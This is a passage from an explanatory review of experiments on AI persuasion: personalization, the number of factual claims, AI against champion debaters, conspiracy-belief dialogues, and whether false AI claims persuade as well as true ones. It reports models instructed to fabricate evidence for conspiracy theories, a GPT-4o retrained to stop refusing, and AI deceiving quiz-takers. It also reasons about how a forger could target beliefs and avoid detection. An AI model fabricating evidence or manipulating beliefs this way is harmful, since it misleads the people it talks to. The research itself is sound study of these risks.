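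The models became less accurate as they made more claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share of its claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Reward modelling made the downloadable models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, and the later version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the earlier one. Fine-tuning on successful conversations improved accuracy without making the models detectably more persuasive.

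Model size was an exception to this trade-off. Among models the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 percentage points for the combination of model, prompt, training and personal data they expected to persuade most, and 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. About 30% of the claims in conversations using that combination were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

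Experiments on real elections also suggest that facts account for most of the persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters talked to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. In the United States, an AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, people who opposed the AI's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate. These effects are larger than researchers usually find for video adverts.

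When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from using facts and evidence, it became much less persuasive. Karina Petrova's PsyPost article *AI can change political opinions* (2025) covers both these experiments and *The Levers*, and attributes the AI's influence in both to the volume of information, not to tailored arguments. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign, as Nature Asia's summary (2025) cautions.

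### Against champion debaters

A skilled human persuader can also adapt to the listener, by noticing what worries them and dropping an argument that isn't working. If this were very valuable, the best human persuaders should have some advantage over a chatbot that mainly supplies facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several kinds of human in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to use the facts-and-evidence strategy.

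The humans in the first experiment included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues that everyone would argue about, researched them for about eight paid hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points on average, 4.6 points less than the AI. The AI also beat ordinary participants by 8.2 points and the winners of a 1,154-person persuasion tournament by 5.6 points.

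The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which may be chance. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

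The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0pp, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write replies of about the debaters' length and wait about as long before sending them. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

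This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. It is weaker evidence that the number of facts caused the advantage, because short, slow messages differ from long, fast ones in other ways. But the number of claims also accounted for most of the variation in persuasiveness across the 13 groups of humans and AI systems.

The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts. Persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it provides no evidence that adapting to the listener made up for having fewer facts. The AI, which relied heavily on information, was also clearly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of the 49 demographic,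 political and psychological subgroups that the researchers examined.

### Why more information may leave less for tailoring to add

A persuader who can make 37 claims has less need to know in advance which one will work. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy and only one would move a particular listener. Someone who can make only one argument has a 10% chance of picking the right one by luck. If personal data tripled that chance, it would add 20 percentage points. Someone who makes nine of the ten arguments already has a 90% chance of including the right one, so perfect data could add only 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as one possible reason that more claims persuade better. Another is that each claim adds a little persuasion of its own, and a third is that people take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

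In *The Levers*, participants without personalization could still tell the AI about themselves during the chat, for example that they were worried about rents or had worked in a hospital. The gain of 0.43pp therefore measures what a profile adds beyond what people say in conversation. It probably understates the difference between a fully tailored conversation and one in which the AI ignores everything the person says.

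Neither point helps a forger who has only one item to show. A photograph or a leaked memo can't cover ten arguments or change in response to a viewer's worries. Tailoring might therefore matter more for a single piece of synthetic evidence than for a chatbot. The closest comparison here is with the single messages in Argyle and colleagues' experiments, where tailoring produced no detectable gain in persuasion, but those were written arguments, not fake evidence.

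The gain also depends on how much people differ in their responses, and on how well the data predict those differences. Suppose a campaign has K messages that are equally persuasive on average. Each person responds to each message somewhat more or less than the average, and these differences are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The campaign's data predict the differences with correlation r, where 0 means that the data are useless and 1 means that they predict perfectly. If each person receives the message with the highest predicted effect, then

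gain from tailoring = r × σ × c(K),

where c(K) is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two messages, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

With four messages, σ = 1.5pp and r = 0.3, the gain is 0.46pp, close to the result in *The Levers*. But σ = 0.5pp and r = 0.9 also give 0.46pp. In the first case, people differ a good deal and the data predict little of that difference, so a better profile could more than triple the gain. In the second, the data already predict nearly all of the difference, so even a perfect profile would add little.

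Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small gain as support for theories, such as Coppock's, that people respond to messages in much the same way. The lack of differences between subgroups in Argyle and colleagues' experiments also supports this view. But comparing subgroups can reveal only differences related to the traits that researchers measured. If an argument persuades someone because they once had a bad landlord or have a cousin in the police, comparing liberals with conservatives will not show it.

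### The case for taking small gains seriously

Hackenburg and colleagues say that an effect of about half a point can matter at scale. Tailoring also costs little once a campaign has the data, because a computer can add a profile to a prompt automatically. A campaign in a close contest might reasonably tailor its messages even for a small advantage.

The scale argument has a limit because a campaign can also scale up without tailoring. Raising the effect from 8.5 to about 8.9pp moves as much total opinion as holding generic conversations with 105 people instead of 100. Tailoring is therefore most valuable to someone who has run out of new people to reach, such as a campaign in a small district that has already contacted every voter. For a campaign that can still find more people, tailoring only modestly reduces the number it needs to reach.

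Much of the effect also wears off. In *The Levers*, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the 0.43pp gain from tailoring fades at the same rate, it would shrink to less than 0.2pp in that time. A follow-up to the debater experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after participants' conversations, found that the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9pp. Repeated conversations might keep the effect higher, but the follow-up did not test that.

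A better objection to the small estimates is that the profiles were thin. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-4 roughly what a marketing database holds, and they accept that some hard-to-obtain information might have made a larger difference. The profiles in *The Levers* were richer because they included people's own explanations of their views. But these were short answers to a survey question about an issue the computer had picked. If someone used a chatbot every day for a year, the company that runs it could know about their debts, their illnesses and which arguments they have rejected. Such a record might raise r in the formula considerably. A covert experiment on Reddit came somewhat closer to this by inferring people's traits from their posting histories.

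Newer models may also make better use of the same profile. The strongest models in *The Levers* date from the first half of 2025. The later experiments with debaters used more capable models, but compared them with people and did not measure how much more persuasive a profile made them.

Paid participants read the messages researchers show them, but a voter scrolling through a phone can ignore a message in a second. One that mentions her own street or occupation might get her to stop and read it. Experiments that guarantee attention cannot detect this advantage of tailoring, which could be larger than the gain they do measure.

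Demographic data also reveal little about why a person holds a view. Two retired teachers of the same age, income and party may both oppose a new housing estate, one because she fears flooding and the other because he thinks the developer is corrupt. Tailoring by demographics would send both the same message.

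## Does answering a person's own reasons work better?

Someone who wanted both retired teachers to accept the housing estate could send one of them evidence about drainage and the other evidence about the developer's finances. Experiments suggest that answering a person's own reason changes their attitude more than arguing about another part of the issue, but few compare such answers with a strong generic message. In *The Levers*, where models received people's written explanations of their views, the gain never exceeded one percentage point.

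### Asking people what they believe and why

Researchers could always ask people for their reasons, but they could not write a fresh reply to every participant in the middle of a survey. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, recalls in *The Fairest Test* that he wanted to study motivated reasoning on issues people cared deeply about, but had no practical way to do it until OpenAI's GPT-3 could write coherent arguments on the spot. In what he and his colleague Patrick Liu call a tailored experiment, participants say what matters to them, and a language model writes an argument about it. The design otherwise follows the usual approach, with random assignment and a control group.

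*When Information Affects Attitudes* uses such experiments to explain why fact-checks reliably change what people believe about a specific claim but barely change their attitude to the policy. It proposes that the corrected belief often has little to do with why people hold the attitude. In two experiments with large online convenience samples (people who are easy to recruit, not a random selection of the public), participants told a language model about a political attitude they held deeply and described the focal belief behind it. A computer then assigned each of them to one of three groups, which received a factual argument against the focal belief, an argument against a distal belief they had not mentioned, or a placebo.

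The focal arguments changed attitudes more than the distal ones did, and the change lasted longer. The distal arguments were not simply bad, since both kinds weakened the beliefs they addressed. The effects on beliefs were still present a week later, though Liu gives the interval as ten days in the version forthcoming in the *American Political Science Review*.

One way to picture the result is to treat an attitude as a weighted sum of beliefs. Suppose flooding has a weight of 0.6 in the first teacher's opposition to the estate, and traffic has a weight of 0.1. An argument that lowers her belief in the flood risk by 20 points then lowers her opposition by 12 points, while an argument that lowers her belief about traffic by 20 points lowers her opposition by 2.

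The difference between focal and distal arguments is larger than the gain from tailoring, because a generic message also answers some people's focal belief. If most opponents of the estate worry about flooding, a leaflet about drainage suits most of them. Let s be the share of people whose focal belief the generic message answers, F the attitude change from a focal argument, and D the change from a distal one. Then

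gain from tailoring = F − [sF + (1 − s)D] = (1 − s)(F − D).

Suppose a message moves readers 6 points if it answers their focal belief (F) and 2 points if it doesn't (D). Tailoring then adds an average of 3 points if the generic message already answers the focal belief of a quarter of its readers, and 0.4 points if it does so for nine in ten. Tailoring to reasons should therefore help most on issues where people hold the same view for many different reasons.

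Challenging a belief that someone cares about could also provoke them. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu had GPT-3 argue against people's positions on the issues most important to them. Mildly worded arguments made people less certain of their positions, while vitriolic ones made people hold them more strongly. This reaction is a weak defence against forgery, since a fake lab report or hospital record would normally have a neutral tone.

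### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists have often treated belief in conspiracy theories as an example of resistance to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that this was partly because the evidence didn't address believers' own reasons. People who believe the same theory can have quite different reasons for it, and a ready-made rebuttal may address none of them. For example, explaining that a rod held out the top edge of the flag on the moon answers someone who doubts the landings because the flag seemed to wave, but does little for a doubter who has never thought about the flag.

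The two experiments included 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model received the participant's explanation as the opening message of a chat, along with the rating and an instruction to change the participant's mind. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same statement again. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

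In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in the second by 12.3 points more (10.1 to 14.7). That was a drop of about a fifth from where people started. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Costello and colleagues contacted these participants again after ten days and two months and found no significant return to the old belief. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

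A University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, reports a much weaker response to personalized rebuttals. Most participants' views afterward were indistinguishable from their starting views, and the model sometimes drifted from its instructions or made unsupported claims. Costello and colleagues had measured an average 10.6-point fall in belief among people who thought there was fraud in the same election. The two results are compatible if a minority of believers changed their views substantially.

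Costello and colleagues' experiments cannot isolate the gain from tailoring, since no group received a well-researched rebuttal that ignored their stated reasons.

### Which part of the dialogue does the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features of the dialogue one at a time to find which ones lower belief. The first of two experiments had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. The table gives the average fall in belief on the 100-point scale in the main conditions.

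| Version of the dialogue | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know in advance that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| AI has instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

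Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version the AI still told believers that the theory was false, and it built as much rapport with them as the standard version did. It relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and in 91% of its opening replies it asked people to think about those the event had affected. But it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Personal attention without evidence had only about a third of the standard version's effect. The instruction removed facts, citations and reasoning together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most. It could also reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so some of the other features may still contribute modestly.

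The short replies contained about half as many words as the standard ones and 8.5 fewer factual claims per conversation. *The Levers* estimates an effect of about 0.3 points per claim, so the short replies should have been roughly 2.5 points less effective. Instead they did slightly better, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. This fits the suggestion by Costello and colleagues that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount of it. A persuader who knows which fact a person needs may not have to supply 25 others. If so, knowing people's reasons would be especially valuable to a forger who can present only one item.

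In the second experiment, 903 participants either had the usual dialogue with GPT-5.2, read a single message that it had tailored to their belief, or chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6, 11.8 and 1.4 points respectively. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a credible interval of 58% to 101%.

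Participants in the first experiment who changed their minds mostly credited facts and logic that addressed what they had said. But people are not always good judges of what persuaded them, and the single message was also tailored. Costello and colleagues list personalization among the features that future experiments should vary.

### Why people's reasons added so little in *The Levers*

In *The Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues did vary whether models had people's written reasons. The gain was tiny, possibly because models without the written reasons could still learn them during the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. If an ordinary conversation answers the focal belief of nine people in ten, the formula above, with its invented values of F and D, gives a gain of 0.4 points, about what the study found.

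If this explanation is right, a single message that already answers someone's reasons should do nearly as well as a conversation. The 79% figure is compatible with that. But in *The Levers*, a static 200-word message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, which is within the credible interval around the 79% figure. So the two results are not clear evidence that knowing a person's reasons makes up for the lack of a dialogue.

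The explanation also implies that one-way messages should gain more from tailoring. Liu and Velez tested such messages in *Issue-Based Microtargeting*, a preregistered experiment with AI-generated audio adverts for candidates in a hypothetical election. They tailored adverts to listeners' demographics, personality traits, or self-named priority issues, and compared them with a generic advert about affordability, one of the best-performing themes in the 2024 US election. Tailoring to demographics or personality had mixed effects, but adverts about listeners' own priorities raised support for the candidate by more than 10 percentage points over the generic advert, about a quarter of the effect of sharing the candidate's party.

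This is the strongest evidence for tailoring so far, because the generic advert was a good one. The size of the gain probably won't carry over to real elections. Voters know nothing about an invented candidate beyond what the experiment tells them, so an advert on the issue they care about most can shape much of their opinion. Liu and Velez describe the result as an upper bound for judging other kinds of targeting. The adverts were also tailored by topic and didn't rebut a belief, which makes them more like the photograph of dead fish sent to Owen, the angler, than the nurse's story sent to Dana.

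| Study | What the tailoring used | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues, single written message | Demographics, party and ideology | Generic written message | None detected |
| Liu and Velez, single audio advert | Listener's own priorities | Strong generic advert | Over 10 points |
| *When Information Affects Attitudes*, counterargument | Reader's focal belief | Argument against a distal belief | Larger and longer-lasting attitude change |
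| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation | Mainly starting attitude and written reasons | Conversation without them | Under 1 point |

Argyle and colleagues' result suggests that a one-way format is not enough by itself, and that the information about the person also has to be about why they hold their view. To settle the matter, a study would have to give a model people's reasons for half of the single messages and half of the conversations, and none of these studies did.

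The studies also differ in who picked the subject. A computer assigned the issues in *The Levers*, and many participants had probably given theirs little thought. When someone makes up a reason to fill a survey box, their attitude depends little on it, so rebutting it achieves little. The focal-belief experiments concerned deeply held attitudes, and participants in the conspiracy dialogues chose the theory themselves.

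### A tailored message among other people's posts

A forged item would usually reach people in a feed, surrounded by other opinions. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) simulated this setting in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, a preregistered experiment with 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they believed a political statement, which could be true or false, and explained why. They then read three responses and could revise their rating. In the control group all three responses came from fellow participants, while in the treatment group one came from a bot. Finally, participants chose which accounts to follow. They repeated this procedure for three rounds.

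The bot's message was tailored more to the reader's tastes than to their reasons. A separate program predicted which news sources and style of argument each participant preferred. The system searched more than 70,000 articles for relevant information, summarized it, and rewrote the summary in the predicted style. Participants who saw the bot moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group. About 70% followed the bot at least once, and they also tended to follow people whose beliefs were more accurate.

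Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot built the same way could spread misinformation. Their experiment supports the concern that a short message can influence people without any dialogue, and can also affect whom they listen to next. It does not show that the tailoring helped, because no group saw an untailored bot. The bot also always argued for the correct answer, whereas the person it replaced could be wrong.

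### Evidence that supports a person's reasons

All of these studies except the one on audio adverts concern correction or counterargument. A forger could also give Ruth, the gardener who already opposes the incinerator, new support for her reasons. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes personalized conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy in which the AI either supported or challenged the participant's stated view. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. That agrees with the small effect of confirming evidence in the gun control experiment.

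People may nevertheless trust a source more when it agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a topic with an AI assistant that argued for or against it. Participants rated assistants that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive, while matching the assistant's personality to theirs had little or no benefit. These ratings don't show whether participants changed their beliefs. A forger might still build trust with items that support a viewer's beliefs before sending one meant to change the viewer's mind.

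### What carries over to forged evidence

The experiments mostly gave people accurate information, or tried to. Some of their lessons should also apply to forgeries, because a reader who doesn't suspect a fake has no reason to treat it differently from genuine evidence. The invented studies in Guess and Coppock's experiments moved people's beliefs, as genuine ones might have. A forged drainage survey could address the first teacher's worry about flooding just as a real one would.

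The size and durability of the effects are less likely to carry over to fabricated evidence. Many conspiracy theories are contradicted by a large body of genuine evidence, so the AI had plenty of facts to choose from, and participants who looked them up later would often have found confirmation. A forger who attacks a well-founded belief has to invent the evidence, and the target may keep meeting genuine evidence that supports the belief. This difference may partly explain why the conspiracy effect persisted for two months. Participants also met the arguments inside a research study, where they had little reason to suspect forgery.

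A forger who targets a focal belief runs a greater risk of being caught, because people often know a lot about their main worry. The teacher who fears flooding may have walked past the site every winter, and would notice if a fake survey put the stream on the wrong side of the road. She might accept a forged traffic count without a second look. Still, the focal fake could have a larger average effect even if many more people spotted it. With the invented values of 6 points for a focal argument and 2 for a distal one, and assuming that a fake has no effect on people who spot it, if one reader in ten saw through the traffic count, the drainage survey would have a larger average effect as long as fewer than seven in ten saw through it.

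## Are an AI's false claims as persuasive as its true ones?

When people are unsure about a claim, an AI can persuade them of a falsehood about as well as of the truth. True claims are more persuasive than false ones among people who already know the right answer. The evidence comes from experiments in which participants read an AI's text or chatted with it.

### Arguing both sides of a conspiracy theory

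The experiments on tailoring mostly used models that tried to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, allowed models to lie. Their four experiments involved 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Those with ratings between 25 and 75 were randomly assigned to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. They sent it four or five messages on average and then rated the theory again.

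In three of the experiments, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence whether it argued for or against the theory. In both cases it began with the participant's own account of the theory, so it could tailor its arguments. The experiments therefore compare tailored conversations that differ in whether the conclusion is true. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

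The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. Belief rose by 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1) when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 points (10.1 to 14.1) when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Costello and colleagues included no control group, because similar earlier experiments had found essentially no change in belief among people who chatted with the AI about something else.

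The two sides differed in ways the averages don't show. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The false side more often produced small shifts, while the true side more often led people to abandon the theory almost completely.

Participants in the first experiment rated the false side higher for new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose slightly more with that side. This may be because everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible, so the truthful model had to contradict them. But when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model argued for its assigned side, participants rated the truthful side better overall.

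Few people's beliefs shifted as much as those of one participant in the second experiment, who began 49% confident that the government was using "chemtrails", aircraft trails supposedly laden with chemicals, to control people's behavior. GPT-4o endorsed the idea with invented evidence, which the fact-check later rated false. The participant ended the chat 99% confident and writing about the need to stand up to people in power. A second chatbot then rebutted the false claims, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%.

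### How much the inventions added

A persuader can argue for a false conclusion with true evidence. Costello and colleagues used an AI with web access to check each claim in the conversations. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the claims supporting a conspiracy theory were false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against one. So most of the evidence for the theories was accurate, or at least not clearly false.

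The third experiment changed the instructions so that the model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table compares this experiment with the others.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, retrained not to refuse | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
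| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The instruction cut the effect of arguing for a theory by about two thirds and had little effect on arguments against one. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In these, it often began to list accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Where the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's.

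By that estimate, the freedom to invent evidence accounts for about a third of the persuasive effect, and selective use of true facts accounts for most of the rest. The estimate is rough because Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, with average ages of 59 and 48, and did not preregister the third experiment.

Other comparisons suggest that fabricated claims may matter even less. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but had the largest effect when arguing for a theory. Neither comparison is controlled, since some theories have more true facts in their favor than others and the models differ in many ways.

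Costello and colleagues use "paltering" to mean misleading people with true statements. The campaign group palters when it shows a genuine dioxin reading from the one day the filter failed. A forger who can show only one item may rely more on fabrication, because one true fact rarely makes a strong case for a false claim.

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which argued for the participant's theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%. Belief fell by an average of 14 points among people assigned to hear it argue for their theory. The other three models followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations, although all four had their developers' default safety settings. The standard version of GPT-4o had complied about as often as the version retrained not to refuse.

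People who said they trusted AI changed their views more, in both directions, and frequent AI users changed theirs less. Political identification made no reliable difference.

### Corrections and public posts

Participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the chatbot might have lied to them, and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. Conditions for a correction were unusually good because it came immediately, the second chatbot had the full transcript, and the participants had just read that they had probably seen false information. Someone who sees a forged report online may never get a correction.

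In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory lowered the share of people who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points, and raised the share who would publish one opposing it by 22.2 points. Arguments for the theory had much less effect. Claude, Gemini and Grok raised the share who would publish a supporting post by 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

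Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say publicly because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. Nobody published these posts, so the result concerns intentions. It may also understate the spread of forged evidence, because writing a post in support of a conspiracy theory means taking a position, whereas someone can forward a photograph without comment.

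### What makes a false explanation convincing

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 589 participants and 11,780 observations. Participants rated the truth of statements such as news headlines from 1 to 5, read feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false". Others also saw a short reason, which the researchers had produced by asking GPT-3 to complete the sentence "This is false because..." or "This is true because...". Some labels were wrong, and the reasons given with them supported the wrong answer.

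Wrong labels had a large effect even without an explanation. They raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Explanations increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points.

Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that the deceptive ones may have been more novel or more emotional. A simpler possible explanation is that people often leaned towards the right answer already. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can rise by only one point after an honest explanation but can fall by three after a deceptive one. The conspiracy experiments largely avoid this problem because their participants began near the middle of the scale, and the two sides had similar average effects in those experiments.

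Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it could be true without the conclusion being true. For example, "The river is clean because the council tests it every year" is invalid, since the tests might find pollution. But invalid deceptive explanations reduced belief in true headlines as much as valid ones did, so readers did not reliably notice bad reasoning.

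Other possible defenses were weak. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably more resistant to deceptive explanations. Wrong labels had more effect on people who trusted AI more, but trust did not change how much the explanations added. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, which Danry and colleagues suggest may be due to overconfidence.

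The experiment used an old model and a small set of headlines, and the researchers chose the explanations carefully to test deception at its most effective. Even so, the results fit the case of Dana, who could follow the invented nurse's reasoning but could not check the facts behind it.

### Does truth have an advantage?

One view is that true claims should be more persuasive because they have more and better evidence behind them. People do respond to the strength of arguments, and a person defending a falsehood must either invent facts or avoid inconvenient ones. The opposing view is that people can't check facts during a conversation, so they respond to anything that looks like a fact. *The Levers* gives the second view some support, since several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

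A quiz experiment illustrates why the two sides can interpret the same data differently. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one.

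Claude's deceptive arguments changed quiz accuracy slightly more than its truthful ones. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong, but people who took the quiz alone were already right 70.2% of the time. Compared with them, participants were 12.2 percentage points more accurate when Claude was truthful and 15.1 points less accurate when it was deceptive.

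Of every 100 answers, about 70 were right before Claude argued and 30 were wrong. Its truthful arguments corrected, on balance, about 12 of the 30 wrong answers (41%), while its deceptive ones spoiled about 15 of the 70 right answers (22%). Truthful arguments were therefore about twice as effective among the people they could still persuade. But a forger who only wants to spread a false belief might care more about the 15 spoiled answers than the lower rate, because when most people know the truth, there are many to mislead.

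In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that AIs were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Across four experiments, participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, rated their confidence, and discussed some of the answers with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. The researchers pooled the cases in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its earlier advice could not distort the comparison. In these cases, the AI changed people's answers 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood.

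Nearly all of truth's advantage came from people who were confident. Arguing for the truth was only about 1 percentage point more successful among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, but about 17 points more successful among those who were 90% confident. The gap widened mainly because the model's estimated success in talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Its estimated success in talking people out of a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%.

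This agrees with the conspiracy experiments, in which all participants were unsure and truth had no advantage on average. It also fits the finding that people's confidence in their own knowledge protected them mainly when their belief was correct.

Arguments seem to expose a falsehood to people who know better, because each claim made in its support gives them something to doubt. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, some participants talked with an AI and others saw only a message naming the supposedly correct answer. On the early questions, where participants were confident and received no feedback, the AI changed 81% of answers in conversation when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. The message alone was no more persuasive when it was true. It succeeded 25% of the time when true and 32% when false.

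A simple model describes how this might work. Suppose an argument contains k false claims and the reader has a chance d of spotting each one, independently of the others. The chance of spotting at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^k.

If a chatbot makes three false claims, roughly the number per conversation in the first conspiracy experiment, a reader with a 5% chance of spotting each one has a 14% chance of spotting at least one. With a 20% chance per claim, that rises to 49%. These detection rates are invented, but they show why the same false claims could persuade an uninformed reader but not an informed one. They also suggest that a forger who shows one fake is less likely to be caught than a chatbot that invents several facts.

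AI seems to help liars at least as much as it helps honest persuaders. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude beat the paid human persuaders by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for right answers and by 10.3 when arguing for wrong ones, though people had little room to do better on the truthful side. Jones and colleagues found that human persuaders changed people's answers 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while GPT-5 did so 78% and 63% of the time. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, but that difference could be due to chance. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) offers some evidence that models are more persuasive when they defend positions they already favor, although their arguments for the other side tended to be rated higher for quality.

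People need to find out that an adviser is always wrong before they discount its advice. Jones and colleagues had an AI advise participants on four questions, either always correctly or always incorrectly. The AI then argued for the wrong answer to a question that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. When participants had learned the correct answer after each question, 67% of those with the reliable adviser accepted its false final answer, compared with 21% of those with the unreliable one. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

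Participants in Liu and colleagues' quiz showed some sign of learning. With each question, they became 1.6 percentage points less likely to accept Claude's wrong answers, but their acceptance of its right answers did not clearly change. Some may have recognized false arguments on questions they knew well and become more suspicious afterwards. Someone who sees one forged document about an unfamiliar subject has no earlier answers to compare it with.

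## Do fabricated images, videos and testimonials change beliefs?

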